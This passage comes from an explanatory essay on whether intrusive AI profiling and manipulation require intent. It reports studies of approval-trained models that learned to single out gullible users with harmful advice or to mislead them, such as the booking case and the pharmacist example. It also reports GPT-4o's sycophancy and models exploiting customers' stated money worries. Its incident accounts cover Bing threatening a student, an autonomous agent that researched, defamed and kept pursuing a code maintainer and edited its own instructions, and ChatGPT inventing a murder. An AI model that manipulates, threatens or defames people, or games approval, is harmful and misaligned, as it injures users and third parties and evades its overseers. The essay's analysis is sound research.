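|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for an urge, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the urge |
| Booking tickets | An apparently successful booking, although the booking tool always failed | To say the booking had worked, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | Advice that led them to try something harmful, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
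| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user's approval could be gamed. The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training, though it had previously given almost no problematic answers outside the advice setting.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of gameable users. They gave the model a short profile of each user, presented as its memory of them. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users' profiles suggested that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave the rest appropriate advice.

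In one example from the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. Her profile described her as extremely trusting of the chatbot's advice. The trained model called her plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

The reward measured approval and contained no instruction to look for gullible people, so the targeting was a by-product of training. But the researchers were looking for manipulation and had designed users who would reward harmful answers, so the result hardly surprised them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that targeting can happen without instruction than that nobody could foresee it.

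Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour by adding standard safety examples to the training data, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see when the booking tool failed.

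Developers who run ordinary tests in good faith could also miss the problem. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the model scored about the same as before on tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Such tests probably contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues let a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes described deceiving people for their own benefit. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these passages may not be evidence of an intention to manipulate.

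### Whether the profiles gave the answer away

One objection is that the researchers almost told the model whom to target. A profile that describes someone as gullible leaves little to infer, so the model only had to learn how to use that information. The cues in the profiles were also clear enough to make targeting a 2% minority worthwhile.

Williams and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the therapy experiment with other cues:

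| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for others | The model learned to target faster than with the original profiles |
| Clear signs in the user's message, with no profile | It again learned faster |
| Subtle signs in the message, with no profile | It struggled after one message but succeeded with a two-turn conversation |
| Nothing at first, only how users responded | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others |

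The colour experiment shows that the model could use an arbitrary detail that predicted approval, without needing the word "gullible" or any idea of vulnerability. But the researchers had made colour a perfect predictor, which no real cue is likely to be. The test with identical opening messages is closer to unprompted inference, because the model had to infer the kind of user from the conversation.

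In all of these follow-up tests, half the users were gameable. If only 2% had been, detecting 75% of them while mistaking 20% of the others for gameable would have lowered the average reward by 0.181. At those rates, targeting raises the average reward only if more than about 21% of users are gameable. A model trained with fewer gameable users would probably become more cautious, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with their share. The follow-up tests show that the model could target users without an explicit label, but not that subtle cues are enough to target a small minority.

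The other half of the objection is that real people may not behave like the simulated users. Williams and colleagues reply that only a few need to. Some people reward answers that confirm what they already think, and others rate an answer before its consequences appear or can't see what the chatbot has done. The researchers add that repeating the experiment on real users would be expensive and could be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated them. This is evidence that people can be fooled into giving approval, but not that a model can learn which people to fool.

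### Ratings from real users

Later evidence suggests that some real users approve of answers that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received more thumbs up than average.

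Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, often because the user regretted it. But they were above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. People who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to give it a thumbs down, so ratings won't reliably correct the problem.

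This study supports the assumption that gameable users exist, but it doesn't show that Claude had learned to single them out. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell how the same person would have rated a better answer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. If gameable users were that rare, the cues would have to be 299 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from any other user before targeting raised the expected rating. Cues that strong are hard to get, but people in crisis sometimes describe their situation at great length, so some of them might provide them.

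Meta has trained chatbots on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, which scores answers during training, to predict when a user would react to an answer with a heart. They combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested the resulting chatbots on Meta AI users. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them, about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000.

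Some of that increase came from the chatbot learning to say goodbye too much, since people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it kept saying goodbye to a user who hadn't finished. The test shows real feedback producing behaviour in a live product that nobody at Meta wanted.

The study by Han and colleagues doesn't show that the chatbot targeted particular users. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but the study compared types of conversation rather than types of user. The reward model received up to ten turns of each conversation, so it could have learned that certain people reward certain answers. Testing that would require giving the chatbot the same request from people with different histories.

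A small group of users can also influence a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback could make a model spread false information to other people.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

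OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not want this behaviour, and its published rules for its models discouraged it. But the risk was foreseeable, since staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before the release. Some expert testers also felt that the new version was slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it. Of the five cases of intent, this was therefore an overlooked effect.

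The GPT-4o update is good evidence that training on approval can harm users without anyone intending it, but it isn't evidence of profiling, because a chatbot can flatter everyone without knowing anything about them. Suppose 60% of users prefer flattery and 40% prefer honesty, and a chatbot gets a reward of 1 when it gives a user what they prefer and 0 when it doesn't. It would average 0.6 by flattering everyone and 0.4 by always being honest. It could get a higher reward by telling the two groups apart, but the flattery alone doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned to do so.

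A chatbot that simply agrees with whatever someone has just said is not profiling them. An angry user and an anxious user may get different answers because their messages differ, even if the model has inferred nothing about either person. To detect profiling, researchers would have to send the same message from users with different histories and check whether those more likely to reward flattery received more of it. The closest OpenAI came to reporting such a result was saying that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

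### Chatbots with a goal

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models for manipulation, but both gave the models a goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, each about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that argued for one side.

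The researchers told Gemini to promote a particular choice without revealing this aim. In one version, they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

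The 8.8% figure shows that a model can use manipulative techniques when nobody has asked for them. But Akbulut and colleagues had asked Gemini to change people's minds and didn't include a version with no goal, so their results can't show how often it would manipulate people during ordinary use. They also left the study of whether models target vulnerable people to future research.

More manipulation did not reliably make Gemini more persuasive. In the policy experiments, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's views, although this correlation doesn't prove that the appeals made Gemini less persuasive. If they did, training a model to persuade people would be unlikely to teach it to use them.

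Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested vulnerability directly in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models acting as customer-service assistants in 540 invented scenarios. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then instructed it to promote the other one. For example, after an airline's assistant recommended a $420 refund, they instructed it to promote a $150 voucher.

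The customer's message included either a vulnerability, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now," or a matching statement that money wasn't a problem. The researchers counted how often the assistant used that statement to pressure the customer. They then calculated the targeting effect, which is how much more the goal increased this pressure on vulnerable customers than on the others. If a goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for those who weren't, the targeting effect would be 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points.

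Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the assigned option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. The table gives the average targeting effect for the nine open models under three kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Distress | Money worries |
|---|---|---|
| Get the customer to choose the option | 6.7 points | 10.4 points |
| The same, but hide the goal and sound neutral | 0.4 points, not significant | 10.2 points |
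| The same as the first, with a score for success and advice to consider the customer's beliefs, wants and fears | 11.6 points | 15.8 points |

The simplest instruction is the most informative about intent because it gave the assistant a sales goal without mentioning customers' problems. The model used those problems without being told to. A real business that wrote such an instruction would intend the sale, but might or might not foresee the exploitation. A business that told the assistant to consider customers' fears would come much closer to asking for it.

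The customers had stated their vulnerability, so the models did not have to infer anything sensitive. The study is therefore evidence that models can exploit personal information without being specifically instructed to, but not that they profile people without being asked. It did not test whether anyone would have followed the advice the assistants wrote.

The results varied widely between models, and a sales goal didn't always lead a model to exploit vulnerable customers. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31.3% of replies under the simplest instruction, but the goal made it less likely to exploit a statement of money worries than the opposite statement, with a targeting effect of −6.7 points.

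Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could tell that a business had given the assistant a goal. They trained detectors on replies from the open models under the simplest instruction. When a commercial model that the detectors had not been trained on was instructed to hide its goal, they did little better than chance at telling its sales pressure from pressure that models applied without a goal. Training on examples of hidden goals helped considerably. But a customer who sees only one conversation would struggle to tell whether the business had asked for the pressure or the model had applied it unprompted.

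## Intrusive behaviour by faulty chatbots and agents

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot looked up a student and threatened to expose him. In August 2024, ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children. In February 2026, an AI agent researched a volunteer who had rejected its code and published an attack on him. These incidents involved released products, and no researcher had set them up to provoke bad behaviour. That also means nobody ran a comparison, and much of the evidence comes from the people involved.

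### Bing Chat and Marvin von Hagen

Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). The new Bing combined a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, so the chatbot could look things up as it answered. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter.

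Five days later, von Hagen asked Bing about himself after joking with friends about what AIs thought of each of them, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). According to Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info*, he introduced himself and asked for Bing's honest opinion of him, and Bing listed where he studied, a student project he had co-founded, his internship at Tesla, his birthday and when he had joined Twitter. It then called him talented and curious, but also "a threat to my security and privacy", because he and another user had extracted its instructions.

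Von Hagen asked whether Bing knew that he might be able to shut it down. Bing replied that it doubted this and warned him of legal consequences. When he said it was bluffing, it threatened to report his IP address and location to the authorities, publish his personal information and "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree".

Bing's replies are fairly well documented. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 503* lists seven reports, including a tweet by von Hagen quoting Bing and one by the philosopher Seth Lazar, who recorded his screen while Bing threatened to blackmail and expose him and then deleted its messages. The order of events is less certain. Fox Business presents von Hagen's exchange as one conversation, but Time quotes a differently worded verdict from Bing, so he probably asked more than once. The personal details were public, and Time reported that Bing got them right.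 There is no sign that Bing carried out any of its threats, and von Hagen didn't feel in danger because the tool could do so little.

Microsoft had wanted Bing to be a search assistant, but a week into the preview, the company wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could drift from its intended tone in conversations of 15 or more questions. Long conversations might confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone.

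Copying the user's tone could explain the later threats, since von Hagen had been taunting Bing. Neither explanation fits the first verdict, which by Fox Business' account came after he had only given his name and asked a question. The search results are a more likely cause. They apparently included his leak of Bing's rules, so the model was answering a question about someone who, according to those results, had broken its confidentiality. In one reply that von Hagen posted, Bing wrote, "My rules are more important than not harming you." If this is right, the hostility came from combining a secrecy rule with a web search. Someone at Microsoft chose both features, and each looks harmless on its own.

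### The complaint of November 2022

Microsoft had received a warning on 23 November 2022, when a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on its support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. As Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Sydney became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". According to Semafor, the customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know what the complaint was about.

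Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had used the name Sydney for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020. The date of Gupta's post also counts against a hoax. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points out that Gupta wrote a week before ChatGPT existed, and the replies closely resemble those that other users received the following February. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, leaving only an archived copy.

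Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, initially said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reports that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases. Microsoft therefore overlooked Bing's hostility, which it could have foreseen by reading its own forum. The personal side of the von Hagen case was harder to predict from Gupta's complaint, which described an abusive chatbot but not one that looked people up. Even so, anyone who knew about the abuse and was about to add web search might have wondered what the chatbot would do with a user's name.

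Microsoft responded to the February reports by limiting the length of conversations. Bing also began declining to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. The length limit would have prevented a long quarrel, but it would not have stopped Bing from looking up von Hagen and judging him in its first answer.

### An agent that researched a critic

In February 2026, an agent named "MJ Rathbun" submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through its user's programs and accounts. By the agent's measurement, the change cut the time for one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, rejected it because the project required a human who understood any new code, and the maintainers had set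 this task aside for beginners to learn on.

The agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists what it did next:

1. It looked up Shambaugh's profile on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and searched for his past contributions. A comment above the commands reads "Research the target".
2. It found at least seven accepted changes of his that made matplotlib faster, and contrasted a 25% improvement of his with its own 36%.
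3. It wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and published it.
4. It posted a link to the attack under the rejected change, addressed to him by name.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post, which claimed that he felt threatened by AI, was insecure and was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him, used it to argue that he was better than this, and presented invented details as fact. His contributions were on record, but the agent had no evidence of his feelings, and it left out the reason he had actually given.

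Rathbun recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of the lessons in its log. The agent planned to watch for Shambaugh's response and consider appealing to the other maintainers. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

### What the operator had asked for

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reprints, the operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack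 or reading it before publication. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running, and it ran for six days after the attack.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. The version that the operator shared described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, refuse to stand down when it was right, and champion free speech. It was not to "be an asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file did not mention researching people or retaliating against them, and the agent arguably leaked no private information, since it used public records.

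The agent could also edit this file. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Early on, the operator had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where it may have picked up ideas. Shambaugh points out that some lines contain spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI writing. He thinks the operator probably wrote part of the file and the agent changed the rest. If so, the agent may have added some of the instructions behind the attack, but the operator had chosen to let it rewrite its own instructions and publish without review.

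Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh found that the agent published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night, which a human could hardly have kept up by hand. But an agent given a one-line order to hit back could have produced the same pattern, so the timing is evidence only against a human impostor. Ruling out an impostor completely would raise the odds of undirected action from 75% to 79% (75/95).

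The evidence for separating the other two explanations comes mainly from the operator, who is anonymous and has an obvious reason to play down their role. The agent wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but in the same comment it was confused about who had deployed it. Its apology and its failure to attack anybody else are somewhat better evidence, because someone using it to stir up trouble would probably have continued. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objects that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. The published SOUL.md only partly answers this, since the operator could have altered it or left out other messages.

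Later research has not added independent evidence. *No One to Blame* (2026) used the incident to test 20 questions about who can be held accountable for an AI system, but drew on three public sources, including Shambaugh's own account.

If the operator's account is true, no human intended the attack. The agent may still have intended it by the looser standard of Carroll and colleagues, which requires only planning, because its log describes research done to expose Shambaugh's supposed hypocrisy. However, a language model produced the log afterwards, so the log may not reflect how the agent chose its actions.

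### A false murder conviction

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the answer also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Holmen has no public profile, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*.

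The privacy group published the answer when it filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March 2025. Its account is first-hand but partisan. The Decoder noted in *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* that nobody has established how ChatGPT got the true details.

Some of the match could be luck. All three children in the story were boys, which would happen one time in eight if ChatGPT had chosen each child's sex at random. The correct home town is much harder to explain by chance. ChatGPT may have learned it in training, in which case it leaked information about a private person. But Holmen had also typed other prompts, so ChatGPT may only have repeated something he had told it.

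OpenAI had not asked ChatGPT to invent crimes, and it warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. noyb argues that this warning does not excuse OpenAI from Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. The Commission's allowance for hallucinations concerns the AI Act, not this duty. The complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" letting ChatGPT produce defamatory answers. The accusation is fair if it means OpenAI knew that ChatGPT made false statements about people. Fortune (2024) reported an earlier noyb complaint that April, four months before Holmen's question, about a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could block the date but not correct it. But nothing suggests that OpenAI knew about the answer to Holmen before he received it.

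OpenAI later changed ChatGPT so that it searches the internet when someone asks who a person is, and it stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb warns that the false data may remain inside the system. This is possible, but the model may have generated the story on the spot without ever storing it as a fact about Holmen. In that case there would be no entry to delete, and a different question could produce a different false story.

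The problem continued after that update. In 2026, the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article containing quotations he had never given. According to Shambaugh, the site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

### Whether the three cases are profiling

A list of facts about someone is not yet a profile in the GDPR's sense, which requires an evaluation or prediction.

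| Case | Information about the person | Evaluation | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | Studies, internship, birthday, leak of its rules | Talented and curious, but a threat | Von Hagen |
| MJ Rathbun | Contributions to matplotlib, other personal details | Insecure, hypocritical, afraid of AI | Nobody, if the operator's account is true |
| ChatGPT | Home town and children | None, only an invented crime | Holmen asked for information about himself |

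Bing profiled von Hagen whether profiling requires a purpose or only an effect. But he had asked for its opinion of him, so only the hostility and the threats were unintended. The case is therefore weaker evidence of unintended profiling than it first appears. It better supports the claim that a faulty system can use a requested profile against its subject.

The agent's guesses about Shambaugh's motives fit the definition well. It used data about him to evaluate his personality, though neither he nor, apparently, anyone else had asked it to. The case also shows how an agent can end up profiling someone without being instructed to. This agent's task was to get code accepted, Shambaugh stood in the way, and it had the tools to look him up.

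Holmen's case is a poor example of profiling. A profile can include a false label, as when the hypothetical music service wrongly classified Ben as a churchgoer, but the service had inferred that label from Ben's listening. ChatGPT attached an invented crime to Holmen rather than evaluating him from his data, since nothing about his home town and three sons suggests murder. This harms his reputation and, by some accounts, violates his privacy.

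All three systems produced a dossier, true or false, on one named person after a trigger. Systematic profiling applies the same assessment to many people, as X's recommender did when it encoded its users' politics. A single dossier can still be profiling under the GDPR, which doesn't require more than one subject. But three dossiers can't show how often chatbots and agents do this. These cases became known because their subjects saw what the system had written, recognised it as wrong and publicised it. In the week that Bing threatened von Hagen, 71% of users' ratings of its answers were positive, according to Microsoft, and nobody has published a count of the hostile answers.

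A single dossier could turn into systematic profiling if an agent researched everyone who rejected its work. Rathbun's log includes a plan to document future incidents and build a case for the rights of AI contributors. Rathbun then kept submitting code to other projects, but Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

### Haste and missing checks

Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot while competing with Google, which was about to release its own. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to move slowly, because reducing the strange and inaccurate answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Semafor reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had assessed the technology thoroughly before release.

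Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk and was more worried about the precedent. Her testimony doesn't establish that the board would have caught the hostility, or that Gupta was talking to the same model.

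Microsoft's executives argued that only a public release could have revealed such problems. Mollman reports that Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, said they would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from NYU Stern, quotes his colleague Yusuf Mehdi making a similar point. Gupta's complaint partly supports them, since it came from an ordinary user rather than a laboratory. But it came from a test that Microsoft was already running more than two months before the February launch, so a wider release was not needed to find the fault.

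More time would have helped only if someone had used it to read the complaints. Microsoft had been testing in India for about two years, though on earlier models. It limited conversation length within weeks of the launch, and that limit was simple enough to have been ready beforehand. Testers would have needed to ask Bing about real people, including some who had criticised or exposed it, to catch its first verdict on von Hagen.

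OpenClaw spread much faster. According to the timeline in *ASTELD* (2026), Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project and was its only maintainer until January. On 30 January, more than 17,000 people bookmarked it on GitHub. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh less than two weeks later.

By then, others had seen OpenClaw agents bother people without permission. On 4 February, Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had given an agent access to his messages. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to random contacts. Boyd called the software "half-baked". The incident showed that an agent could contact outsiders in ways its user had not approved, though it did not suggest that one would research and attack a stranger.

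In the Shambaugh case, no human read the post before the agent published it. A slower release might have given Steinberger time to make human approval the default. That might not have changed the outcome, because this operator had told the agent to stop asking and could have switched approval off. But a slower release matters more for software like OpenClaw, because nobody can withdraw it. Microsoft could change Bing for every user at once, whereas Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, with no central actor able to shut its agents down.

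Haste explains the Holmen case least well. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a tight schedule in spring 2024, though a company representative quoted in the Sun Journal said OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier, tested version if the results were alarming. No evidence connects that schedule to the answer Holmen received. ChatGPT had been public for almost two years by then, and its tendency to invent facts was well known. A delay would not have removed that tendency. Having ChatGPT look people up stopped this particular falsehood, but it also let ChatGPT gather real facts about anyone a user names.

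## The argument that intrusive profiling requires intent or careful design

Microsoft chose to connect Bing's chatbot to a search engine, and the person who ran MJ Rathbun chose to let it publish without review. A sceptic could point to a choice like this in every case so far and argue that profiling never just happens. At its most convincing, the argument makes four claims:

1. Useful profiling takes work. Someone has to choose the data, name the trait, store the result and find a way to act on it.
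2. Faults produce noise. If a system exploits people in a coherent pattern, somebody wanted it to.
3. Companies profit from profiling, so "accident" is an excuse.
4. Every known case contains a human decision somewhere.

Shoshana Zuboff (2015), in *Big other*, defends a version of the claim about profit. She describes big data as the foundation of surveillance capitalism, her term for a "deeply intentional" way for companies to make money by predicting and changing people's behaviour. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog supports part of the claim about human decisions. In *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018), he argues that the design of technology is never neutral and that privacy law should regulate it.

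Both views allow for individual profiles that nobody intended. Zuboff attributes the intention to a business model whose assumptions are largely tacit, so an engineer can serve it without thinking about profiling. If design is never neutral, a careless design can invade privacy just as a deliberate one can.

### What design adds

Deliberate profiling can take a lot of work. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built Priva-See to imitate how an advertising company might use language models to profile smartphone owners. Their app requested access to contacts, calendars, location and photos. It took only ten photos from each phone, favouring screenshots and folders with names such as "private" or "secret", and it sharpened pictures of receipts and identity documents so that a model could read them.

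The researchers then prompted two open models to infer sensitive traits, including politics, relationships and medical diagnoses. Next, a model picked the five inferences about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The researchers spent a lot of time tuning these instructions.

In all, 465 people installed the app and rated the results:

| Participants' rating | Share of inferences |
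|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Some of the accurate inferences were intimate, such as that one participant had ADHD and took Concerta for it. But nearly a third of the inferences were wrong, even though the system could read people's calendars and show only its best guesses. If a carefully designed system makes this many errors, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that one not designed for profiling would do as well.

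The ratings probably overstate the system's ability to infer in some ways. Almost a quarter of the inferences were about "the user or someone close to them", which is easier to get right than a statement about one person. Others involved little inference, such as a car insurance policy number that the system had apparently simply read. But Radway and colleagues used eight graphics processors and allowed about three minutes per person, and they expect a large company to do better.

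The study also didn't test a version without the photo rules or the final selection, so it can't show how much either added. Radway and colleagues cite earlier research in which major data brokers averaged 24.4% accuracy when identifying people's gender and age group, and companies still bought their data. An accidental profile could therefore be commercially useful even if it was often wrong. The brokers' task was different from Priva-See's, so the figure doesn't prove that Priva-See was twice as good.

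A recommender can get each of the things on the sceptic's list without anyone planning a profile:

| What profiling needs | Priva-See | A recommender trained on follows |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Phone data selected for sensitive content | Records of follows that the platform already keeps |
| A target | Sensitive traits named in the prompts | The next account a user will follow |
| Storage | Written statements about each person, later deleted | Each user's position in the embedding |
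| A way to act | Choosing ads, in the industry it imitates | Ranking accounts |

An advertiser has to know what a profile means for it to be useful, whereas a recommender only needs numbers that improve its predictions. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti removed political information from their reconstruction of X's recommender, it became worse at predicting what X had recommended, so the information had been useful even though nobody had labelled it.

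The claim is more plausible for profiles that people can read, sell or use elsewhere. To sell a list of left-wing users, X would first have to find the direction in its embedding that corresponds to political leaning, using the kind of search Bouchaud and Ramaciotti carried out. Chatbots are an exception because they write in words. ChatGPT's memory contained readable notes about people's health, although OpenAI had instructed it not to save such information unprompted.

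Chatbots can also receive revealing data without anyone selecting it for them. Monteiro and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that people routinely put sensitive information into ordinary conversations, and that a model may be able to infer more about them with repeated use. They add that removing names and other identifying details can't fully solve this problem.

### Coherent patterns that nobody aimed at

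The claim that faults produce noise fits some of the incidents, such as the murders that ChatGPT invented. A chatbot that gives harmful advice only to gullible people looks more like something a person planned.

But training can also produce a coherent pattern of behaviour, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward. When Williams and colleagues trained a model to win users' approval, it learned to single out gullible users, although nobody had told it to.

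Suppose an investigator finds that the music service plays sad songs only to people who struggle to stop listening. Before this finding, the investigator considered three explanations equally likely. The invented figures below show how often this pattern would appear if each explanation were true, and how likely each explanation is now that the pattern has been found.

| Explanation | Chance of producing the pattern | Probability afterwards |
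|---|---|---|
| Somebody aimed at it | 90% | 59% |
| Training for listening time produced it | 60% | 39% |
| A random fault produced it | 2% | 1% |

The sceptic is right that the pattern almost rules out a random fault. But it is much weaker evidence of whether someone intended the profiling or optimisation produced it. To tell which, the investigator would need to know what the company rewarded in training and what its staff wrote about it.

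Faults can also be coherent if a system makes the same mistake every time. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested five leading models on 300 harmless tasks in mobile apps. Their most persistent privacy failure was filling in optional personal details that the task didn't need, which the paper attributes to over-helpfulness. An outsider who saw only the completed forms might think someone had told the agents to hand over as much personal data as possible.

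Priva-See's mistakes also followed a pattern. A third of the inaccuracies that participants described involved wrong assumptions about income, such as that someone in a wealthy area was wealthy too. This mistake may have been more common because of the sample, since 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population. A lender that used such guesses would consistently misjudge poor people in rich areas, even if nobody there intended to.

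### Profit as evidence of intent

The best support for the sceptic's suspicion of companies comes from cases where they presented a business decision as a technical fact. When asked about stored search histories in 2009, Google's Eric Schmidt said that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff (2019) calls this misdirection. Search engines don't have to keep users' histories, and someone at Google had decided to keep them.

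Zuboff's account of how Google began using the data is less helpful to the sceptic. Google at first treated its search logs as waste, then used them to improve its search engine. After the dot-com crash, under pressure from investors, it began using them to match ads to users. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. According to Zuboff, the data were initially just "found" as a by-product of searches, and Google later pursued them aggressively.

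By this account, profit explains why Google kept the data and collected more, but not why the data existed to begin with. Likewise, profit could explain why the music company kept a profile of its listeners' religion after discovering it, but not why its software had learned their religion.

Zuboff's larger theory is also disputed. Breckenridge (2020) reviewed her book on surveillance capitalism and found its main hypotheses still speculative at the end. Hafermalz (2021) worries that such a deterministic view may support the hype that algorithms are all-powerful.

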